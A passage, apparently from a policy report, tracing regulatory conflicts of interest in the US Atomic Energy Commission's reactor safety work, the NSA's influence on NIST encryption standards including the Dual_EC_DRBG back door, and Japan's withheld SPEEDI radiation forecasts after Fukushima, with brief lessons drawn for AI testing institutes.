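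Palfrey and Beck eventually gave way. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but he gave no figure. When an anti-nuclear campaigner asked Palfrey for the study, he replied that no new report existed or was planned.

Walker thinks reactor engineers lost little, because the drafts contained no major new findings. The damage was to the AEC's honesty as a regulator. In his NRC history, he concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

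### Who controlled the safety research

The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed licence applications, but its Division of Reactor Development ran the safety research. The division's main job was to develop new reactors, and Milton Shaw, a forceful advocate of the fast breeder reactor, directed it from 1965. That July, a group of the AEC's outside advisers reported a "serious lack of interaction" between the researchers and the regulators. The AEC set up an internal committee, which had met 14 times by November without ranking the research projects or settling who should direct them. Regulators continued to complain that Shaw's division didn't always tell them what projects would cost or when they would finish.

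The most important project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho on which researchers would study the loss of cooling water. The AEC had hoped to have it ready by 1965. By early 1970, Shaw's division expected the main nuclear experiments to begin in late 1974.

Much of this delay had little to do with the AEC's double mission. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. In 1967 the AEC changed the project's purpose from studying an unchecked accident to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign brought construction nearly to a halt for two years. Regulators wanted that change as much as Shaw did. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards because a faulty part could spoil an experiment, though Phillips objected that such standards made little sense for a reactor meant to have an accident.

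The budget is better evidence of mission conflict. In the late 1960s the White House budget office refused to let safety research grow as the AEC wanted. Shaw responded by cutting research on light-water reactors, the type that companies were building, which use ordinary water as coolant. Yearly spending on them fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Safety research on breeders rose from $5.2 million in the 1969 fiscal year to $7 million in 1970. Breeders did raise serious safety questions, but Shaw was moving money from plants that would soon open to a technology that the AEC hoped to promote next. The commissioners supported him, so the regulators probably could not have stopped it.

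### What emergency cooling had to do

Research on light-water reactors mattered more after 1967 because the AEC had lost confidence that the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete, would hold in the radioactivity if the core melted. A task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported in October 1967 that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building. Public safety then depended mainly on keeping the core from melting.

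Engineers worried most about an accident that began with a break in the largest pipe carrying water to the core. The water would rush out in what they called a blowdown. Control rods could stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing heat, at first up to about 7% of the earlier level, with no water to carry it away. In a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that would be up to about 210 megawatts.

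The emergency system had to get new water into the core well before the fuel reached its melting point, because the thin zirconium tubes that held the fuel, called cladding, could fail first. When very hot, zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen, which can explode, and more heat, and it makes the tubes brittle. If the tubes shattered, or swelled enough to close the gaps between them, water could no longer flow through the core, and the core might melt even with the emergency system running.

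Half of Ergen's group came from industry, and the group thought the existing systems were adequate. Ergen and a minority considered writing a dissent because many of the conclusions rested on judgement, but they dropped the idea after the others agreed to revisions. The regulatory staff and the ACRS both thought the final report was too optimistic. Only small laboratory experiments supported it, and the LOFT tests were still years away.

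### What the Idaho and Oak Ridge tests found

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests on a small model built to prepare for LOFT. They heated an artificial core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The contractor, by then the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, reported in February 1971 that the tests indicated "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

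The model was a poor copy of a power station. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where a commercial plant had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests could not show that a real system would fail, but they did show that the calculations behind the licensing decisions had missed a large effect. Those calculations could not reliably predict whether the effect would also occur in a full-sized reactor.

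Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee meanwhile tested the cladding. Manufacturers' experiments had suggested that it would swell by no more than 60%, but the researchers found that swelling might exceed 100%. The manufacturers also said the cladding would survive at any temperature up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). In the Oak Ridge tests, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. The damage therefore depended on how long the cladding stayed hot as well as on its peak temperature, which made it difficult to set a safe limit as a single number.

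Oak Ridge had corrected the manufacturers by running its own tests, as the theory of redundancy predicts. But the laboratories depended on the AEC for money. Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' review of the results, learned from Shaw's division that there was no money to reassemble the Idaho model, which was in pieces awaiting an upgrade. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

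The AEC tried to keep the results secret, at first even from the Joint Committee. The regulators took part. Harold Price, the director of regulation, wanted no public discussion until Hanauer's group had reported, partly because the news could delay dozens of licences. Two members of the Joint Committee then heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and the *Washington Post* reported it on its front page on 26 May 1971.

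### Interim rules and public hearings

The AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling on 19 June 1971 and formally published them ten days later. Companies had to show by calculation that, after a pipe break:

- the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and cool before it became brittle;
- no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam;
- the system would still work if all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, between a quarter and a third of the total, escaped through the break.

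These rules limited how much heat a reactor could produce, and a few plants faced reductions in output of up to about 8%. Shaw thought the rules were too cautious. Walker nevertheless argues that the AEC issued them mainly for political reasons, since Hanauer's group had not finished its work and new tests might have settled more questions. At the time, more than 50 plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to open hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder.

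The criteria did not settle the dispute. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's doubts that the 2,300°F limit would prevent brittleness in all conditions. Some of Hanauer's colleagues distrusted the computer programs that companies would use to show compliance. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called for a halt to new operating licences. By December the AEC had drafted amendments, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts, reviewed in its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972). Also in December, a licensing board said it did not have enough information to license the Indian Point II plant.

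To avoid repeating the argument for every plant, the AEC held a single set of hearings, which opened in January 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, scientists from the semiscale project travelled to Washington for the hearings, and the safety margins once assumed for emergency cooling had to be "revised downward". Walker and Wellock describe bitter testimony and front-page headlines. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim criteria. Until then, most of them had discussed the criteria only in private.

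The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed changes to the interim policy, and the final rule made small but important revisions. Meanwhile, the AEC had refused to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power because the interim criteria were allegedly weak. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal in May 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). Walker notes that the open questions about emergency cooling later proved solvable with time and money. The critics were therefore right that the AEC knew too little, but their demand to close plants relied on an equally uncertain reading of the tests.

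### How much the double mission explains

Immature science explains much of this history. In 1965 nobody had run a large power reactor for long, and an independent regulator would have had the same 1,500 reactor-years to work with. But this uncertainty was a reason to spend more on research into the reactors the AEC was licensing, and the AEC cut that research. Uncertainty also does not explain why the AEC told outsiders that a study did not exist.

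The industry also put pressure on the AEC. Manufacturers considered much of the safety research unnecessary and resisted paying for more, and their association advised the AEC to withhold the accident study. But the AEC sometimes acted against their wishes. It set the temperature limit 400°F below the one they had defended, and in 1967 it had issued detailed reactor vessel guidelines that the industry disliked.

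Congress may explain the AEC's priorities better than industry does. The Joint Committee wanted breeder reactors and quick licences, and the AEC worked hardest on both. As with the US Forest Service and timber, it is hard to separate the agency's own wishes from those of Congress. Each new licence also weakened the case for safety research. The budget office asked why that research should keep growing when the AEC was already declaring so many reactors safe.

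After the semiscale tests became an embarrassment for the AEC, Seaborg for the first time asked the budget office to restore money for light-water safety research, and he obtained $2 million. One of the AEC's senior reactor officials thought the research needed another $30 million or $40 million. The timing suggests that lack of money was only part of the problem, because the AEC made light-water safety a priority only when neglecting it began to threaten the growth of nuclear power.

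### The split of 1974 and Three Mile Island

Critics had long argued that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the industry it promoted. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave its development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office. Safety was only one motive for the reform. Nixon had asked for a new agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, and one aim was to license plants faster. Japan made a similar separation only after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

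On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency system started as designed, but unclear instruments misled the operators, who did not realise what was happening and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies reached the environment.

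The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. Part of the problem was that the NRC could call a safety question "generic" if it affected several plants, then license each plant without answering it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked for further study of possible accidents before the reactor that was later damaged began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the request as generic, and the NRC granted the reactor its operating licence two years later.

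The NRC's offices also failed to pass on warnings to each other. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. An NRC publication listed the incident as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. One inspector tried for about five months to get colleagues to take the matter seriously, then went directly to two of the commissioners and met them a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

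The NRC had also looked less closely at some equipment because it had a back-up. The valve that stuck open did not count as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could stop the leak, and the second valve did not count because the first was in front of it. Both therefore escaped the strictest review.

The Kemeny Commission also called the NRC's research programme inadequate and found that industry opposition had delayed instruments that would have helped the operators. Separation had removed promotion from the regulator's legal duties, but the older conflict survived in a weaker form because politicians could count the licences the NRC issued and had no similar measure of its safety work. The same could happen to an AI testing institute that left an economic ministry, if ministers judged it by how many models it cleared and how quickly.

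One accident is limited evidence of whether the reform worked. The NRC was only four years old and had inherited its staff, its habits and many half-built plants from the AEC. Walker and Wellock credit the split with making safety decisions harder to override for the sake of development. Some of the failure was again scientific, because research had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the accident began with a small leak that operators made worse. Manufacturers were partly right when they complained in the 1960s that regulators were studying unrealistic accidents.

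After 1979 the NRC tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also created an office to review reports from working reactors, because problems like those at Three Mile Island had occurred elsewhere and nobody had put the information together.

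## The NSA and NIST: a spy agency's influence on public encryption standards

While the Atomic Energy Commission's two missions distorted its own decisions, the NSA's damaged the work of another agency, NIST. The NSA protects American systems, which requires strong encryption, and spies on foreign ones, which is easier when encryption is weak. NIST writes public encryption standards and relied for decades on the NSA's advice.

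NIST's standards apply to unclassified US government systems, but companies around the world also use them, so a weak standard can expose banks and phone users as well as officials. NIST had few people who could judge the NSA's advice. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) describes NIST as a small part of a civilian agency, with limited technical staff.

### The Data Encryption Standard

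In the mid-1970s NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) from an IBM cipher named Lucifer. It consulted the NSA, which influenced the design of the S-boxes and the length of the key. S-boxes are tables that help scramble a message by replacing one group of bits with another, and the key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt the message.

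Nobody explained the changes to the S-boxes, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Academic researchers later discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages carry through the cipher. The new S-boxes resisted it, while Lucifer's original ones did not. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager, recounts this in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review of NIST by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) and a panel of experts.

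The key shrank from 128 bits in Lucifer to 56 in DES, which allows 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so even a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find. Lipner notes that a short key made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the same panel, knew of no technical reason for choosing 56 bits over 64, and NIST has no written record of the decision.

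Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, estimated that the 56-bit keys used in DES were inadequate by 1977, the year the standard came out. He based this on NIST's decision in 2013 that 80-bit keys were no longer adequate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a key with 24 fewer bits becomes inadequate 36 years earlier. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

The NSA had therefore made DES harder to break by mathematical analysis but left it easier to break by trying every key. This would have suited an agency with more computing power than its rivals, although the evidence does not prove that this was the motive. The NSA later corrected a weakness in a standard for digital fingerprints of files. Its advice was often good, but NIST could not easily tell which of the NSA's missions a given piece of advice served.

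### Who was supposed to be in charge

In September 1984 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-145, that gave the NSA's director a leading role in securing government computers, including those with sensitive but unclassified information. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the campaigning group Electronic Privacy Information Center, an assistant to the director wrote in a memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and taken the job from the standards bureau. This fits Downs's account of agencies that try to expand their territory.

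Many in Congress did not want a defence agency to control civilian information. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) summarises the hearings. The NSA's director, William Odom, argued that a larger role for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) would duplicate the NSA's work. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, thought the two agencies would complement each other, but conceded that the NSA had some skills the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

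The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for standards that protect sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau could draw on the NSA's advice where appropriate. It had no authority over classified systems or many military ones. The Secretary of Commerce issued the standards, and the president could reject or change them but had to notify Congress.

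In March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed a memorandum with the NSA on how to apply the act, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). The memorandum created a working group of three members from each agency to review planned security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it might then go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved.

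Congress's auditors told a House subcommittee that the NSA appeared to have gained more than the advisory role the act gave it (Socolar, 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). The NSA could delay a project NIST wanted, and the president might stop a standard before it came out, without Congress being told. NIST answered that the review covered only proposed research and gave the group no power over standards. Even on that reading, a dispute halted the work, so the NSA had something close to a temporary veto.

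A 2010 memorandum replaced the earlier one. Its paragraph on joint review omits the 60-day procedure, but the working group still reviews techniques before publication. NIST explains that a 2002 law also directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA, partly to avoid conflicting standards.

### A random-number generator with a back door

Encryption needs random numbers because an attacker who can predict a key can decrypt whatever it protects. A computer usually collects a little physical randomness and uses a formula to generate many more numbers from it. The computer keeps a secret number, called the state, and updates it as it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later output. A web server that opens a secure connection sends some of this output unencrypted and uses other output to make secret keys.

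In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding P to itself *s* times gives the point *s*P. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from P and *s*P on a large, well-chosen curve.

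Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. When the secret state is *s*₁, the generator calculates:

- its output, *r*₁ = x(*s*₁Q);
- its next state, *s*₂ = x(*s*₁P).

On this curve there is always a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. Someone who has only P and Q cannot feasibly find *e*, but whoever created the points could have chosen *e* first and calculated one point from the other.

Suppose an attacker knows *e* and sees *r*₁. The curve's equation turns this coordinate back into the point R = *s*₁Q. (It also allows R's mirror image, which leads to the same result.) The attacker then multiplies R by *e*:

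*e*R = *e*(*s*₁Q) = *s*₁(*e*Q) = *s*₁P

The first coordinate of *s*₁P is *s*₂, the generator's next state, so the attacker can predict its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page by cryptographers who studied the algorithm, 32 bytes of output are enough for the attack.

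In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe trying the attack on real security software with colleagues. They did not know *e* for the official points, so they substituted their own. With 16 processors, they recovered the state from one library made by RSA Security in less than three seconds. A Microsoft library took up to about three hours when they had data from only one connection.

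### Why NIST kept the algorithm

The algorithm reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST provided the editor for X9's work on random-number generators, but its staff focused on designs they understood better than this one. According to Felten, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In an internal draft, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey wrote, "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on the algorithm's security and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

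In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. That private key is the information an attacker would need. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss that alternative publicly.

X9's members learned of the possible back door in 2005. The NSA said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other points, but it recommended the NSA's points and required them for certification.

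In 2006, academic cryptographers found a different fault, in that some outputs were slightly more likely than others. NIST could have reduced this bias by discarding more bits of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical. The NSA said discarding more bits was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

A revision in March 2007 made the back door easier to use. The 2006 version let software mix extra input, such as the time, into the generator's internal state, which often blocked the attack. The revision added another update of the state after each request, so the attack worked again if the attacker could guess the input. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this better. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) sets out a theory in which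 the NSA noticed the obstacle and persuaded NIST, which knew nothing of the back door, to remove it.

The standards bodies that approved Dual_EC_DRBG did not do so independently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted its own standard without the algorithm. In 2003 the American delegation objected to the whole document and offered an early version of X9's text as a replacement. ISO included the algorithm in 2005, before NIST did. This supports the prediction that testers who depend on the same source tend to miss the same things.

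### The warning, the leak and the review

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, presented the attack at a cryptography conference. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, point out that the standard did not explain how Q was derived. They showed that a back door was possible, but not that anybody had the secret number. The security expert Bruce Schneier publicised the problem that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, which also described the earlier discovery of bias. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and kept the algorithm.

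In September 2013 newspapers reported that classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products.

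NIST advised against using the algorithm within days of the September reports and removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. By then, more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, although NIST cautioned that this did not show how many people used it.

Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA remains circumstantial, though strong. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. In 2014, Richard George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive arm, said the NSA wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That does not explain why the agency would pay a company to make it the default for customers, or why it discouraged discussion of another way to generate Q.

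NIST's shortage of staff explains some of its mistakes. Its experts were busy with other projects, and the NSA knew far more about elliptic curves. But others had identified the danger by 2005, and NIST could have acted without proof of a back door, either by choosing new points through a public procedure or by dropping the algorithm. NIST staff told the panel that they had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

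Preneel called NIST negligent but did not have enough evidence to decide whether it had knowingly helped the NSA. NIST did not always defer to the NSA. After criticism, it withdrew an NSA-recommended method for authenticating messages.

The 2014 review advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, consult more outsiders and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Funding was an obstacle, and FCW reports that the committee's chairman called NIST's workload "mission impossible". NIST began requiring its standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions and completed new written procedures in March 2016, according to NIST.

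### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

An intelligence agency can exploit weaknesses it finds as well as those it plants. When the NSA discovers an unknown flaw in popular software, it can tell the manufacturer, whose fix then protects both American users and foreign targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret for spying and accept the risk that criminals or another state will find it too.

American agencies use the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the interests of the different agencies. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. An agency that wants to submit a flaw it has found notifies the NSA, which acts as secretariat and informs the others. Agencies with an interest then discuss how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable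 it is for intelligence or police work.

The charter gives seats on the review board to the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part under Defense, and the FBI under Justice. A National Security Council official directs the process. The board votes if it cannot reach agreement, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials.

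Commerce, NIST's parent department, has a formal say in decisions about whether to disclose flaws. But the NSA, which has a strong interest in the outcome, also runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep some flaws from being disclosed. Agencies do not always take the side one would expect. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that NSA hackers themselves wanted to disclose some especially dangerous flaws.

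Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to harm. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA method for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which used the method, disrupted British hospitals and other organisations.

AI models that find many flaws quickly make these decisions harder, and Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change as a result. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and repairing flaws that AI has discovered (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations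 decide what to patch first.

### Whether to separate attackers from defenders

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a five-member group to review American surveillance. In December 2013 it proposed making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group saw a conflict of interest, because staff who find a way into a foreign system have a reason not to tell colleagues who would close it. It also thought companies would more readily trust a separate defensive agency. The group further urged the government not to undermine encryption standards and to have most newly found flaws fixed quickly.

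The government kept the NSA as one agency. In February 2016 its director, Michael Rogers, announced a reorganisation that merged the defensive and signals-intelligence directorates into one operations directorate. The NSA's reason was that both worked on the same networks and technology and needed each other's knowledge. Staff who break into foreign systems can tell defenders which protections fail, and can learn from them how adversaries attack. Critics expected companies to become more reluctant to report flaws to the merged organisation. In 2019 the NSA gave defence its own leadership again by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate within the agency.

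Supporters of separation can point out that distrust spread beyond Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had also generated the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. According to Preneel, most experts believe these curves have no back door, but Felten advised NIST to generate new ones in public. Outsiders who know that an adviser benefits from hidden weaknesses may reject its sound advice too.

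Those who want to keep the NSA involved can point to DES, because without the agency's help the standards bureau might have approved a cipher with a serious flaw that academics had not yet discovered. The same trade-off applies to the NSA's role in testing AI models.

NIST reduced its reliance on the NSA for expert criticism of its later encryption standards by holding open competitions, in which cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break each other's. A government cannot easily do the same with an unreleased AI model, because the developer will not give the public a copy to attack.

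## Fukushima: ministries that held radiation forecasts and did not pass them on

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactors' cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and over the next few days the wind carried radioactive material over nearby towns. Several government bodies had forecasts of where it would go, but the public saw none until 23 March. Unlike NIST, which had lacked the expertise to judge the NSA's advice on encryption, the Japanese government had both experts and forecasts, but the forecasts did not reach the people deciding where residents should go.

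### Who was responsible

| Body | Main tasks in a nuclear accident |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power | Supply data on the reactors and the radioactive release |
| Science ministry | Maintain the forecasting system and support radiation monitoring |
| Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office | Write safety guidelines and advise the government |
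| Prime minister's office | Lead the emergency headquarters, which ordered evacuations |

The forecasting system was SPEEDI, short for System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. It used data on weather, terrain and the amount of radioactivity released to calculate how a radioactive cloud would spread. A government committee of inquiry describes the official plan in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of its December 2011 interim report. NISA was to send data on the release to the science ministry, whose contractor, the Nuclear Safety Technology Center, would run SPEEDI. The ministry was then to send the results to NISA, the NSC, the prefecture and a local emergency base near the plant. Officials had practised this in Fukushima in 2008.

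In the real accident, the data on the release never arrived. The chapter of the same name in the committee's final report of July 2012 traces part of the failure to November 2010, when the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, found that a cable was too short to connect a relay unit to its back-up battery and did not go back to fix it. This probably made little difference, because the battery might have lasted only about two hours, and the government's own data line failed about two hours after the earthquake.

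### Forecasting without knowing the release

The contractor switched SPEEDI to emergency mode at 16:49 on 11 March. Because it did not know how much radioactivity was escaping, it assumed a release of one becquerel per hour, a tiny amount, and produced a new forecast every hour. In the model, the dose at any place is proportional to the release:

dose rate = *Q* × *d*

Here *Q* is the true release rate and *d* is the dose rate that SPEEDI calculates for a release of one becquerel per hour. Without *Q*, nobody could tell whether a village faced a dangerous dose, but *d* still showed which way the plume would go and which places would get the highest doses.

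A measurement on the ground could convert SPEEDI's relative doses into actual ones. To use invented numbers, if SPEEDI gave village A four times the dose of village B, and a monitoring car measured 40 microsieverts per hour in A, officials could estimate about 10 in B. (The microsievert is a unit of radiation dose, and Japan's normal limit for the public was 1,000 a year.) The NSC began making such calculations on 17 March, but it had few measurements because the disaster had disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts, and damaged roads and fuel shortages delayed the monitoring cars.

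AI test scores have a similar weakness when the testers lack knowledge of real threats.

### Who received the forecasts

The hourly forecasts went to the science ministry, the NSC and the emergency centre in the economy ministry. The local base received them by fax, and the prefecture received them by email from the night of 12 March. According to the interim report, only the prefecture's monitoring centre used them, to plan where to take measurements. The other bodies thought forecasts without real doses had no practical use, and did not consider publishing them.

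The agencies also ran SPEEDI using their own assumptions about the releases. NISA did this 45 times by 15 March and the science ministry 38 times by 16 March. The NSC did it once and kept the result for internal discussion. Soon after 1:30 on 12 March, NISA gave one set of forecasts to Cabinet Secretariat staff working for the prime minister's office, with a note that the forecasts were unreliable. The staff treated them as background material, and neither they nor NISA told the prime minister, Naoto Kan, about them.

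Meanwhile, ministers were drawing evacuation zones as circles around the plant. They chose a radius of 3 km on the evening of 11 March, 10 km early the next morning and 20 km that evening. The deputy head of NISA and the chairman of the NSC, whose organisations were both receiving SPEEDI forecasts every hour, advised them on all three. The advisers relied on earlier drills and on guidelines that defined zones by distance.

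The forecasts reached most of the bodies on the official list, including possible rivals, so this was not the hoarding that Busuioc found among European police forces. The problem was that each recipient could assume somebody else would decide what the forecasts meant. Having many recipients did not help much, because they all lacked the same data and dismissed the forecasts for the same reason.

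### How SPEEDI changed hands

On the evening of 15 March, science ministry staff in a car measured 330 microsieverts per hour in the town of Namie, northwest of the plant. At that rate, anyone who stayed outdoors would have received a year's permitted dose in about three hours. The ministry thought it could not interpret the reading alone because it had no reactor data, and it asked the prime minister's office to decide who should do what.

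At a meeting at about 8:00 the next morning, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, assigned the science ministry to collect and publish measurements. The NSC would evaluate them, and the emergency headquarters would act on that evaluation. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI. Later that day, the science ministry's leaders decided that forecasts belonged with evaluation, so the NSC should run SPEEDI and publish its results. They told the NSC orally and sent it the two operators. The NSC started using SPEEDI but did not think it had taken the system over, so each body could regard publication as the other's job.

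Here a ministry gave away a task, whereas theories of turf usually describe agencies fighting to keep tasks. Halperin's account of organisations that shed work outside their core mission fits better. The day before the transfer, reporters had asked the ministry to publish the forecasts, so the system had also become a likely source of blame. The timing suggests the ministry may have wanted to avoid that blame, though Edano's instruction gave it an innocent reason for the transfer.

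It is also unclear how far officials kept quiet for fear of panic. The interim report said a participant in a science ministry meeting on 15 March had worried about causing "unnecessary confusion". The final report withdrew this after other attendees contradicted it. The evidence is firmer for April, when the science ministry, NISA and the NSC planned to withhold forecasts based on assumed releases because they thought the public would find them confusing.

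### When the public saw the maps

On the morning of 23 March, calculations by the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) suggested that infants in some places outside the evacuation zone could have received thyroid doses above 100 millisieverts, the level at which its guidelines called for iodine tablets. The NSC told the prime minister's office and published the result that evening. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to Prime Minister Naoto Kan, had been asking the science ministry for more radiation monitoring since about 13 March. Hosono said he was first shown the forecasts on 23 March, according to the environmental group Bellona (2011). The US Embassy in Tokyo already had some. *21MAR 0031 Speedi Data* (Hinds, 2011), an email released by American regulators, forwards a forecast that the Japanese contractor had sent out just after midnight on 21 March.

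The hourly forecasts took another month to come out. By mid-April the three bodies had nearly agreed to release them to people who filed a formal request. That near-agreement resembles negative coordination, in which each ministry mainly guards against harm to itself. On 25 April the three bodies asked Edano to approve a partial release, but he told them to publish everything. They finished by 3 May.

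### The evacuees from Namie

Namie had to evacuate about 21,000 people. After the 10 km evacuation order on 12 March, town officials moved their office to Tsushima, a district in the northwest of the town, more than 20 km from the plant, and many residents went there too. In *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (2011), Onishi and Fackler report that the officials had no guidance from Tokyo and expected the wind to blow south. The evacuees stayed three nights. Children played outside, and some parents cooked rice with water from a mountain stream.

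The wind changed direction several times, though Onishi and Fackler write that it was blowing towards the evacuees. SPEEDI forecast that the plume would go out to sea on the morning of 12 March, then northwest and north that afternoon, when one reactor building exploded. Later body scans found much more caesium in Namie residents who had left late that day than in those who had left promptly. On 13 and 14 March the wind mostly blew out to sea again. The largest release over land came on 15 March, and that afternoon the plume turned northwest, towards Tsushima.

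The mayor had decided that morning to move everyone farther away, to the city of Nihonmatsu. The inquiry concluded that people who set out from about 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. Many residents of Minamisoma, a city to the north, took a similar route through the village of Iitate.

The government already had forecasts for that day. The local emergency base received one at 2:32 a.m. that predicted higher doses to the south until late morning and to the northwest in the evening, according to Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. In its own review, the science ministry said that SPEEDI had helped it quickly send a monitoring team to the northwest. The ministry thus trusted the forecasts enough to decide where to measure radiation, but nobody used them to warn the people who lived there.

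### The American survey

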